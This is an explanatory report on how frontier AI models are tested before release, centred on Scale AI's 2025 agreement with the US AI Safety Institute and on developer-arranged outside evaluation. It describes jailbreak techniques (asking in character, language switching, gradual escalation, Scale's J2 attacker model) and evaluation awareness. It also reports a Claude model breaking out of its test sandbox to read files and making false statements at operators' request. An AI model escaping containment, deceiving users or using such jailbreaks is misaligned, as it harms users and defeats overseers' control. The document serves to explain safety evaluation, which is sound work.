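# Government-authorised and independent testers of AI models before release: the Scale AI agreement and what followed

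## What pre-deployment evaluation is, and who carries it out

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its release. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Such a model acquires its abilities through training rather than from a list written by engineers, so the developer (the company that trains and releases the model) learns what it can do largely by trying it out.

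Developers do most of this testing themselves. Public institutes, private companies, nonprofits and academic groups do the rest as outside evaluators. In February 2025, Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, became the first outside company authorised to test models on behalf of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a small office within the federal standards agency NIST. People still disagree about who should test frontier models and who should authorise the testers.

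Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that people sometimes use "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" interchangeably and sometimes mean quite distinct things by them. In the narrow sense, an evaluation is a test of the model itself. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, and may include such tests. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to see what goes wrong.

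Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, instead groups assessors by the kind of work they do. Some generate facts, as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the nonprofit METR do when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. Others analyse evidence that someone else produced, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Buck suspects that the two jobs need very different skills, and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both.

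### From training to release

Developers start testing a model before it is finished, using copies saved during training. Christina Knight, who worked at US AISI before moving to Scale AI, mentions repeated rounds of red teaming during development in Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025), a podcast transcript. Late in training, the developer teaches the model how to answer and what to refuse, so a result from an early copy may no longer hold for the version that customers get.

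Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, illustrates the remaining stages. Anthropic ran its own pre-deployment evaluations. Customers with early access also tried the model, and Anthropic published some of their comments in its announcement. Because Anthropic selected them, these comments are closer to testimonials than to safety findings.

While an outside partner was testing a later version, Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which testers run it, and read files outside. The partner observed the incident, and Anthropic rated it as low in severity, decided how to tell the public, and reported it.

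The release decision comes next, and it can limit who gets access to a model and what they can use it for. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to everybody once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. Anthropic released the next model in two forms. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

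In the United States this decision belongs to the developer. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a government review before release, but a voluntary one that stops short of licensing, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (The service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the developer's freedom has had limits in practice.)

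The developer publishes a system card with the model, reporting the tests and their results. System cards are long and, like other long reports, contain mistakes. Anthropic had to correct its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The card described a change in the grading of one benchmark, a standardised test, but the runs behind the published scores did not yet include that change. A reader without access to the model could hardly have caught this error.

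Testing continues after release because users do things that no tester thought of, and developers change safeguards and issue new versions. Anybody can download the files of a released open-weight model, so outsiders can test it without the developer's cooperation. But the developer can no longer take the model back, which is a large part of the case for testing before release.

### What the tests look at

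Some tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. For example, a tester might give the model a company's accounts with one wrong entry and see whether it finds the error. Safety testers run the same kind of test on more dangerous work. They often want to know the "uplift", which is how much further a person gets with the model's help than without it. A chemistry answer that can be found in any library adds little uplift, even if it looks alarming.

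A low score on a capability test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's abilities elicitation. It includes writing better prompts, giving the model access to tools and sometimes training it further, and it takes time and skill.

Evaluators test behaviour separately from capability, because a model that can lie convincingly will not necessarily do so. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on situations roughly like that of a shop's chatbot instructed to tell customers an item is in stock when the inventory it has been given shows none. The model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed operators' instructions to make false statements despite having the correct information. Behavioural tests can be unreliable because a model may recognise that it is being tested,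 which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently.

Testers also examine safeguards, which are meant to block whatever the developer has decided users shouldn't get. These include refusals that the developer trains into the model and filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A simple test would be to ask for the recipe for a dangerous homemade firework and, after the model refuses, ask again as a character in a short story. Asking in character is a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's rules. In her conversation with Frazier, Knight lists other jailbreaks, such as using odd characters, switching languages, and gradually turning a long, friendly exchange harmful.

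She describes red teaming as two kinds of work. Testers first probe widely, using people or another model they have jailbroken for the purpose, to find where the model being tested is weak. They then target those weak points, and the developer can use the results to fix them.

A good result on one of these counts is little evidence about the others. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are configurations of a single model, so a test of what Mythos 5 can do in biology is also evidence of what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed. But a test of Fable 5's safeguards is no evidence about Mythos 5, where the relevant ones are off. Knight adds that safety depends heavily on who uses a model and for what. She wants people to stop treating a test of the bare model as a guarantee for every product later built on it.

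### The US institute and its three names

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced US AISI on 1 November 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, which calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and helps industry agree on standards. In keeping with that role, the new institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could test for emerging risks.

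Knight calls an AI safety institute a "government backed scientific office". By her count, there were ten such institutes or close equivalents worldwide in mid-2025, and only the EU's AI Office was a regulator. The British institute came first and changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) had no power to regulate and could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave US AISI access to major new models before and after release.

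President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would help industry write voluntary standards, reach voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons named first.

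The testing itself probably changed less than the rhetoric. Knight said, before the name change, that the early institute had already concentrated on national security and public safety: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and the use of models to develop other models. Authenticating AI-generated content did drop off the list of tasks, while assessing foreign rivals' systems and defending American technology against "burdensome" regulation abroad were added.

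By mid-October 2026 CAISI had been given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an order President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word that of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre remains very small for such a mission, with $10 million a year and no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

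### How an outside evaluator gains standing

Anyone can test a public model and publish the result. An evaluator needs access to test an unreleased model, and some recognised standing for the result to carry official weight. There are several kinds of standing, listed here in rough order of legal force.

| Standing | Who grants it | What the grantor checks | What the evaluator can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
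| Contract with the developer | The developer | Whatever it chooses: skill, security, price | Access to the next model, and any fee |
| Research agreement with government | A government body | Whether a joint project serves its own aims | The joint project |
| Authorisation | A government body, by agreement | Whether this evaluator can do the government's testing | The role of testing on its behalf |
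| Accreditation | An accreditation body, public or private | Competence and impartiality, against a published standard | The accreditation, though it may go on testing |
| Registration | The authority that keeps the register | Required information, sometimes minimum conditions | Its place on the register |
| Licence | The state, under a statute | The conditions in the statute | The legal right to act as an evaluator |

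The cases do not all fit neatly into these categories. Scale AI counts as an authorised tester, but its partnership with the centre is legally a research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) identifies it as a CRADA, a standard contract under which a federal agency and a private partner do research together. Authorisation to test also does not give a tester the authority to make decisions. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and "ultimately make the policy decisions".

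Accreditation is routine in other fields, and NIST itself runs a programme that accredits laboratories. But accreditation requires a published standard to check a laboratory against, and much of the work towards one for frontier models is still under way. NIST did not ask for comments on a first public draft of guidance about measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 24 November 2026. The draft covers best practice, which is still some way short of a standard that an evaluator could pass or fail.

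In its weak form, registration means that an evaluator files its details and appears on a list. In a stronger form, it can amount to a licence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, required accounting firms to register with an oversight board before they audited listed companies, and gave the board power to revoke the registration. In AI, a state could require developers to hold a licence to release a model, testers to hold a licence to evaluate one, or both. Several US bills and laws provide for approved private assessors, called independent verification organisations.

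Official standing is also a poor guide to independence, because a government's authorised tester might have to keep everything secret while an evaluator under contract to a developer might be completely free to publish. It is more useful to ask, as Bogen does, whether the developer controls which systems the assessor sees, what the assessor may ask, and how much of the findings anyone else can read.

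People who agree that outsiders should test frontier models disagree about how to arrange it. Some would let developers choose and hire their own evaluators. They argue that voluntary cooperation gives skilled people access to the models quickly and can change as fast as the technology does. Others want government staff to do the testing, because a public body does not depend on the developer for its income and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. A third group would have the state license private testers and hold them to public rules, hoping to get the private sector's expertise without letting developers pick the most lenient tester.

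## What the Scale AI agreement provided for

On 10 February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris, Scale AI announced that it and the US AI Safety Institute would work together on better ways of testing frontier models. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, which drew on an advance release from Scale, went further, reporting that the institute had selected Scale as the "first third-party evaluator authorized to assess AI models on its behalf". Scale AI's *Company Updates & Technology Articles*, the index to its blog, called the company's tests "AISI-approved". A research partner, an authorised tester and an officially approved tester are different things, and the details Scale gave mostly described a research partnership, with an offer to developers attached.

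### How the testing was to work

The institute and Scale's research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), were to write new tests together. Testing would be voluntary and open to developers of any size, who would go to Scale rather than the government.

Scale AI would run the tests and give the developer the results, ideally early enough to improve the model before release. The developer would decide whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad, a network of ten countries that included Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Canada. According to Scale, a developer would need to test a model only once, because every institute could read the same results. The US institute would use the data to understand the technology better and to inform standards and policy.

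Scale described no passing mark, no duty to report a bad score and no power for anyone to delay a release. If Scale's tests showed that a small company's model for writing software made far more mistakes than the company believed, the company could retrain the model, release it as it was or drop it, and could keep the result to itself.

Scale compared its tests to those that measure whether a student is ready for college. American applicants can often choose whether a college sees their scores, and those with low scores have a reason to withhold them. If developers did the same, the institute would learn mostly about models that had done well. It could infer something from a developer's decision not to share results only if it knew which developers had taken the tests, and Scale did not say whether it would give the institute that information.

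The government already had better terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agreements of August 2024 let the institute's own staff examine their new models. NIST also planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. By November 2024 the two institutes had released a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through Scale, the government would see a test result if the developer agreed, and might never get access to the model. Scale also did not specify how much access it would need, for instance whether a developer would have to supply a version with the safeguards switched off.

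### The subjects of the tests

Scale said the tests would measure performance in domains that "may include subjects such as math, reasoning, and AI coding". These are mostly of interest to customers. They have some bearing on safety, since a model that writes good software may also be good at attacking it, but a tester worried about chemical weapons would not start with mathematics.

SEAL had worked on evaluation since 2023, and most of the work Scale listed in the same announcement was on more dangerous subjects than those it named for the new tests. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests models for knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity that could help someone do harm. SEAL had also built BrowserArt, a stress test for AI systems that browse the web, and MHJ, in which people try to get round a model's safeguards over a whole conversation. Only Humanity's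 Last Exam, a reasoning test made with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was close to the subjects of the new tests. The day after the announcement, Scale presented J2, a technique that uses a jailbroken model to attack the safeguards of other models. Scale reported a success rate of over 90%, nearly as good as that of professional human red-teamers.

Scale did not explain the mismatch. Perhaps it was thinking of its customers, since a small developer has more use for a trusted coding score than for an official finding about nerve agents. Tests on weapons also need specialists, some of whose knowledge is classified. The list was open-ended, though, and the first test under the agreement was about chemistry.

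### The reasons Scale gave

Scale AI argued that without private testers, governments would have to build their own testing facilities, which would be expensive and slow and would probably still not keep up with demand. It also argued that small developers would benefit. The institute's voluntary testing had previously involved only large companies, as FedScoop noted, but a developer of any size could now go to Scale.

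The government later built its own testing capacity anyway. By May 2026 the institute, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of advanced unreleased models, according to NIST. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, a testing platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In-house testing was evidently feasible, but Scale may still have been right about demand, because 40 evaluations would not be enough if every developer wanted one.

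The argument about small developers is harder to judge because there is no public sign that any of them came to Scale for testing. Scale did not say what testing would cost, and for a company with little money, a fee could be as much of a barrier as a lack of contacts in Washington.

Testing a model once for everybody would work only if foreign institutes accepted a private American company's results in place of their own. Scale did not say that any had agreed to this, only that it looked forward to setting up similar programmes with other members of the network. Two months later, in his written testimony as Scale's chief executive, *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, Wang (2025) urged Congress to give NIST more resources and to use the ten-country network to spread its measurement methods abroad. He did not mention the agreement with the institute, although it would have been an obvious example.

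### What Scale signed

Almost everything publicly known about the agreement comes from Scale. NIST announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not appear to have announced the one with Scale. Neither side seems to have published the text. There is no public information on fees, whether Scale had any exclusive rights, the criteria the institute used, or whether other companies competed for the role. Scale promised interested developers more details "in the coming weeks", but these do not seem to have appeared.

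Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the idea for the partnership came out of the company's dealings with the institute when the government first set it up. He said Scale could build good evaluations, while the government had expertise on the risks and could bring people together. Scale had also joined the consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups that NIST assembled to work on AI safety, as Scale AI announced at the time. This suggests that the partnership grew out of a working relationship rather than a competition, though it does not rule out a competition.

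Sehwag (2026), writing for Scale in *Introducing DualChem*, reported that the parties signed their joint research agreement, a CRADA, in February 2025. A CRADA is not a purchase, unlike the one-year contract that the Defense Department gave Scale in 2024 to work out how to test its language models. It also does not give the partner any public office.

NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) is a template for such contracts. The parties can change its terms in an appendix, and NIST may have revised it since 2018, so it is only a guide to what Scale probably signed.

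Under the template, the two sides attach a research plan that sets out who does what, and they promise only reasonable efforts to carry it out. NIST treats the plan as confidential business information, but either side may disclose the project's title. If Scale's agreement followed the template, its research plan would answer most questions about the agreement but would be the part NIST was least likely to release.

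The template has a space for money from the partner but none for money from NIST. A company that signs it therefore has to find its return elsewhere, perhaps in fees from developers or in the partnership's effect on its reputation. The company can also get a licence, which may be exclusive, to patents that arise from the work. The template does not give the partner an exclusive right to collaborate, so NIST could have signed similar agreements with Scale's competitors.

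The terms on data raise a more difficult point. Both sides agree to exchange all data first produced under the agreement, and each may use the data for its own purposes. Yet Scale told developers that they could keep their results from the institute. Both could be true if Scale's tests for a developer were its own business and only the writing of the tests was joint research. The research plan presumably settles this. (The template also protects confidential data that the partner produces alone and at private expense. NIST may not pass such data on without the partner's written consent, unless the law requires it.)

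Each side must give the other 30 days before publication to check for confidential or patentable information, but the clause gives neither side a veto over findings it dislikes. Either side may end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and NIST may end it immediately if a foreign company or government takes control of the partner. Meta's purchase of a large stake in Scale in 2025 would not have met that condition, because Meta is American.

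Two further clauses in the template make the word "authorized" look weaker. The first says that the parties are independent and neither is the other's agent, so a tester on these terms works in its own name even if people say it tests on the government's behalf. The second bars the parties from using each other's names on related advertisements, products or services, and from implying that the agreement is an endorsement. If Scale's contract kept that second clause, calling its tests "AISI-approved" was at best risky unless the institute had accepted the wording.

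The institute could not have given Scale much authority, since it needed the developer's consent for its own tests of unreleased models. "Authorized" probably meant only that the institute had agreed to let Scale run tests that the two had written together. A CRADA alone does not imply even that agreement, because NIST requires one from every member of its AI consortium, which is open to all organisations with something to contribute.

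### What came of it

In July 2025, Scale AI wrote in *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) that it had been developing standard criteria with CAISI and "serving as a voluntary testing platform for AI model builders". The document named no models, developers or results, so readers could not tell from it whether any developer had used the platform.

In February 2025, Scale described the government creating benchmarks and independent bodies doing the technical testing. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), from May 2026, says instead that Scale built and ran the benchmarks, while the government supplied expertise and interpreted the results for policy and standards. The difference may only be looser or tighter wording for the same joint work. But in the later account Scale is the main writer of the test questions, which gives it a good deal of influence over what the tests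 find.

In the same post, Scale complained that the US government had no standing, independent capacity to evaluate models, and that developers controlled which tests were run and what became public. The complaint is odd because Scale had been the government's authorised tester for 15 months. Scale wanted a larger programme in which the government would commission tests from private evaluators, so it had an interest in making the existing arrangements look inadequate. Its point about developers' control is still fair, and it also applies to Scale's own 2025 scheme, which let developers decide whether to test at all and whether to share the results with anyone.

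The agreement's first published product, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, more than 20 months after the parties signed. It is a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as how to design molecules and the steps for making them. Experts assembled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. According to Sehwag, specialists from CAISSI and elsewhere in government helped set the benchmark's scope and categories.

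DualChem contains questions that might come from either a legitimate chemist or someone planning to poison people, whereas earlier benchmarks had concentrated on plainly harmful requests. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that the same process for synthesising a protein, for example, could lead to a good material or a bad one. A model that answers every such question may help somebody make a weapon, but refusing them all would make it useless to chemists.

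Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They generally got about half the answers right, and the best got roughly 67%. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed considerably from the experts'. Sehwag was most surprised that models answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use. Her team had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Teaching a model to spot dangerous questions may therefore not be enough to make it refuse them.

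This work is useful, but it differs from the service that Scale advertised in February 2025. The government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. FedScoop did not report that any developer had requested the test or that any of the 30 models was unreleased, and anyone can test a released model without authorisation. The partnership clearly added the government's expertise and a set of questions that were not in the models' training data. Fenkell said that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they learn the particular test and score higher than their ability warrants.

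More testing may have taken place than the public record shows. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could not share details of other work with the centre. A developer might also have used the service without disclosing it, as the scheme allowed.

No other authorised tester seems to have followed Scale AI, although FedScoop's word "first" suggested that others would. The closest case is OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing across organisations without exposing their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on evaluations in which the model, the data or the questions have to stay confidential. For example, an evaluator might put secret questions about weapons to an unreleased model without showing the questions to the developer or taking a copy of the model. That would remove one practical obstacle to outside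 testing, but NIST said nothing about OpenMined testing models on its behalf.

### Agreements with other governments

Scale has also made agreements abroad, though they look different from the network of shared testing it described in 2025. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI Safety Institute at a forum in Seoul. Scale AI (2025) said the two would do joint research and red teaming, build new benchmarks, and help develop international safety standards. They would also work on policy, including how South Korea implements its AI Basic Act. The memorandum provides for sharing data, but Scale did not say that it would test models on the Korean institute's behalf or that Korea would accept results from tests done in the United States.

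The agreement with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, announced in July 2026, produced a benchmark within about four months. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes this test of how well models handle Singapore's law. Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions and left necessary facts out of 760 of them to see whether the model would ask. For example, a question about the penalty for speeding can't be answered without the driver's speed and the type of vehicle.

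Without web search, the 19 models met an average of 53.8% of the mandatory grading criteria, and the best met 69.8%. In about 39% of the cases with missing facts, they asked no clarifying question. These results are relevant to people who might use a chatbot for legal advice, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk. They also count against testing a model once on behalf of every country, because a Korean regulator can learn very little about how a model would handle Korean law from its score on Singapore's.

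In its May 2026 post, Scale also mentioned similar arrangements with Britain and other governments but did not give their terms. Scale says it builds AI services for the Qatari government and has contributed to Oman's national language model, which makes it a supplier of AI in those countries rather than a tester.

### How the agreement differs from accreditation

Accreditation would have settled several questions that the agreement leaves open. The comparison below uses accreditation as it generally works for testing laboratories, and NIST's template where Scale's own terms are unknown.

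| Question | Accreditation | The Scale agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What must the tester satisfy? | A published standard for competence and impartiality | Criteria that neither side has made public |
| Who checks? | Assessors from an accreditation body | The institute, by a process it has not described |
| Which tests does it cover? | The kinds of test listed in the accreditation | Tests that Scale and the institute write together |
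| Who else can qualify? | Any laboratory that meets the standard | Unknown; no second tester has come to light |
| How does it continue? | The body reassesses the laboratory from time to time | For an agreed term, unless either side gives 30 days' notice (template) |
| What may a customer conclude? | The laboratory can do this kind of test properly | The institute chose to work with Scale on the tests |

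The biggest difference probably concerns impartiality. Wang told Congress in 2025 that Scale supplied training data to Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Scale might also be asked to test these companies' models. An assessor would have had to examine how Scale kept the two businesses apart and decide whether the separation was adequate. The institute may have done this too, but it has published nothing that would let a reader judge.

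However, accreditation was hardly available in February 2025. An accreditation body normally needs an established method that an assessor can watch a laboratory follow, such as a method for measuring lead in drinking water, and testers of frontier models were still working out what to measure. A public institute and a private lab can make progress on that problem by writing tests together.

Some people in the field no longer accept that excuse for the lack of an accreditor. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a new body to accredit and fund AI evaluators and protect their independence. Its case rests partly on the premise that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests by developers or by vendors whom developers choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, given CAISI's 40 evaluations, but the premise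 fairly describes the route that Scale offered, in which developers decided whether to have their models tested and could withhold the results from the government.

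## The case for voluntary testing arranged by developers

Most outside testing of frontier models is done at the developer's request. The developer chooses an evaluator, agrees terms, hands over an unreleased model and decides what to do about the findings. Scale's 2025 scheme left developers much the same choices, but most engagements do not involve an officially authorised tester. No US federal law requires developers to arrange such testing.

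The fullest defence of the arrangement comes from developers. In August, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, published a report on how its members use outside assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published in November, includes extracts from the company's contracts. The Forum and OpenAI both have an interest in keeping choices about testing with developers, but they also have the most experience of making them.

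### How an engagement runs

To find out whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon, OpenAI might go to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. SecureBio publishes the practices it follows in every assessment. Together with OpenAI's account, these show most of the steps involved.

OpenAI decides whether to involve outside assessors, which ones, and when, and then agrees on terms with them. The assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement so that OpenAI can share confidential information. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and it rules out payment that depends on the result. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others.

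By default, OpenAI gives evaluators a version of the model meant for the public, and it gives them more access when a test requires it. SecureBio asks for two versions. One should be as close as possible to the product customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards. The other should have no safety filters or safety training, so that SecureBio can see what a user would get if the safeguards failed. OpenAI calls a model that will answer any request, however harmful, "helpful-only". OpenAI has also let some evaluators read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, because this text may show that the model is underperforming on purpose.

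SecureBio chooses its own methods and runs the tests. It keeps one set of questions that nobody outside has seen, and compares a model's score on that set with its score on questions SecureBio has shared. A much lower score on the private set suggests overfitting. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores. If a developer knew which question about growing a virus its model had answered correctly, it could train the model to fail that question without removing the underlying knowledge.

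The developer then sees the draft and can flag confidential business information for removal, but SecureBio gives it no authority to hide a bad result. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

OpenAI's contract extracts give the developer more control. One allows an evaluator to use its work for non-commercial research, but requires OpenAI's written approval for any publication. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work and anything it learned by using a model that isn't publicly available on the planned publication date. This applies to individual versions and snapshots, so findings from a helpful-only version could remain confidential long after the ordinary product goes on sale.

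Another, less strict extract ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on generally available model versions. OpenAI presents these extracts as illustrations, so the terms presumably differ between evaluators. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. SecureBio may well have negotiated better terms than those in the stricter extract, but an evaluator with no reputation and no other clients would find that harder.

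OpenAI summarises outside assessments in the system card, and the evaluator may publish its own longer report. SecureBio does so where disclosure is appropriate, to prevent others from taking its findings out of context. OpenAI says it "regularly" makes outside assessments public, which does not commit it to publishing all of them.

### Who the evaluators are

The same few names recur, and each has a speciality.

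METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. More recently, METR has studied whether agents might do things that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop them.

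Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer did not intend. Irregular, a private security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. SecureBio covers biology, and its Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark that OpenAI lists among its outside evaluations. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for examining what AI agents do and has evaluated how chatbots behave in conversations about mental health. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

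OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, released in August 2025, give a good idea of how evaluators divide the work on a single model:

- METR looked at long-horizon autonomy, which is how far the model could get on long tasks without help.
- SecureBio's virology benchmark covered biological knowledge.
- Irregular assessed the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- Outside testers also examined scheming, deception and attempts to escape oversight.
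- Others checked whether the model's plans for laboratory work were feasible.
- A panel of biology experts tried out dangerous scenarios of their own.

Government testers often work on the same models as independent testers. OpenAI reported in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that, for o3, it had worked with the American and British institutes as well as METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. Outside assessors received early versions and the final release candidates.

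Developers' demand for this work has grown since then. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR, the American public radio network, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their use of outside evaluators by autumn 2026.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions of outside assessment: confirming the developer's results, testing the model by different methods, and adding expertise or staff. OpenAI divides its own collaborations into three forms that roughly match these functions.

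| Forum's function | What the outsider does | Closest form at OpenAI | OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Checks the developer's tests and reasoning | Methodology review | gpt-oss |
| Robustness | Tests the model by methods of its own choosing | Independent evaluation | GPT-5 |
| Supplementation | Supplies knowledge or staff the developer lacks | Probing by subject-matter experts | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 |

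Confirmation can mean rerunning the developer's tests, which the Forum suggests where a result is surprising or falls just short of a danger threshold. Repeating a test can expose a mistake in the original set-up or a score that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. But it is expensive, and a frontier model may give different answers to the same question, so two honest testers may get different scores.

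A reviewer can also examine the design of a test without running it. Cybersecurity tests are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The reviewer might ask whether success requires the skills of a real attacker or only a talent for puzzles. In what the Forum calls a holistic review, the outsider checks the whole argument from the test results to the claim that the model is safe, and might find, for instance, that the developer treated its failure to find a danger as proof that there is none.

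OpenAI asked for a methodology review of its gpt-oss models because they are open-weight. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to the level its own safety rules class as "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did the hostile retraining itself, and outsiders spent several weeks reviewing its methods and results. In response, OpenAI changed the final procedure, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. OpenAI argues that a fully independent test would have achieved less, because few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and skills to run such an experiment.

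Cooperation worked well here, but the reviewers could only improve a test that OpenAI had already decided to run. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that methodology reviewers work within the developer's framework and can miss errors that appear only when someone runs the test. If a developer has overlooked a kind of risk, outsiders are more likely to discover it when they choose the tests themselves.

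The expert panels were more like consultancy. OpenAI gave biologists a helpful-only model and asked them to work through their own scenarios from beginning to end. The biologists then scored how much the model would have helped someone like them and how much it would have helped a novice. A question-and-answer benchmark could easily miss the difference between a fluent summary and the practical detail that gets a beginner past a difficult step.

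### Why leave the arrangements to developers

A developer watches its model through months of training and sees failures that an outsider would not know to look for. If its staff notice that a model has suddenly become good at interpreting photographs of laboratory equipment, they can ask a virologist to test it that week. The Forum also points out that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. It proposes that developers use light checks on models far from any danger threshold and save open-ended testing for those close to one.

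This is a strong reason for evaluators to listen to developers, but a weaker one for letting developers make the final decisions, because a developer that knows where the problems are also knows how to steer evaluators away from them. Developers' knowledge also has limits. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders may be especially helpful in highly specialised or classified fields, where developers may lack the data or expertise.

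Confidentiality supports the case for voluntary testing. A developer that feared leaks would probably hand over only a finished product. Because evaluators accept secrecy and security rules, OpenAI has been willing to give some of them models without safeguards and, in other cases, access to a model's reasoning. Some details are also dangerous to publish. A full description of a model's safeguards could help an attacker get round them, and SecureBio withholds material that could help someone make a weapon.

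However, a developer can protect its secrets without a right to approve the whole report. A contract could let the developer remove trade secrets within a fixed period but not change the conclusions. SecureBio's redaction rules are already close to this.

Defenders can also argue that voluntary testing adapts faster than law. Evaluators once tested models mostly as chatbots, by asking them questions, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). They have since had to learn to test agents, and could do so without waiting for legislators to amend a law. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. By 16 November OpenAI had agreements with four groups. The agreements fell short of his promise, but few legislatures could have produced even a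 weak version of it in nine weeks.

The most ambitious argument is that a fixed rule would lock in testing methods while the science is still immature. If Congress had written a testing law in 2023, it might well have prescribed a list of questions for chatbots, and developers might still be putting those questions to agents. The Forum doesn't go quite that far, but it notes that there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities and that assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. It wants the science and everyday practice to advance alongside longer-term standards.

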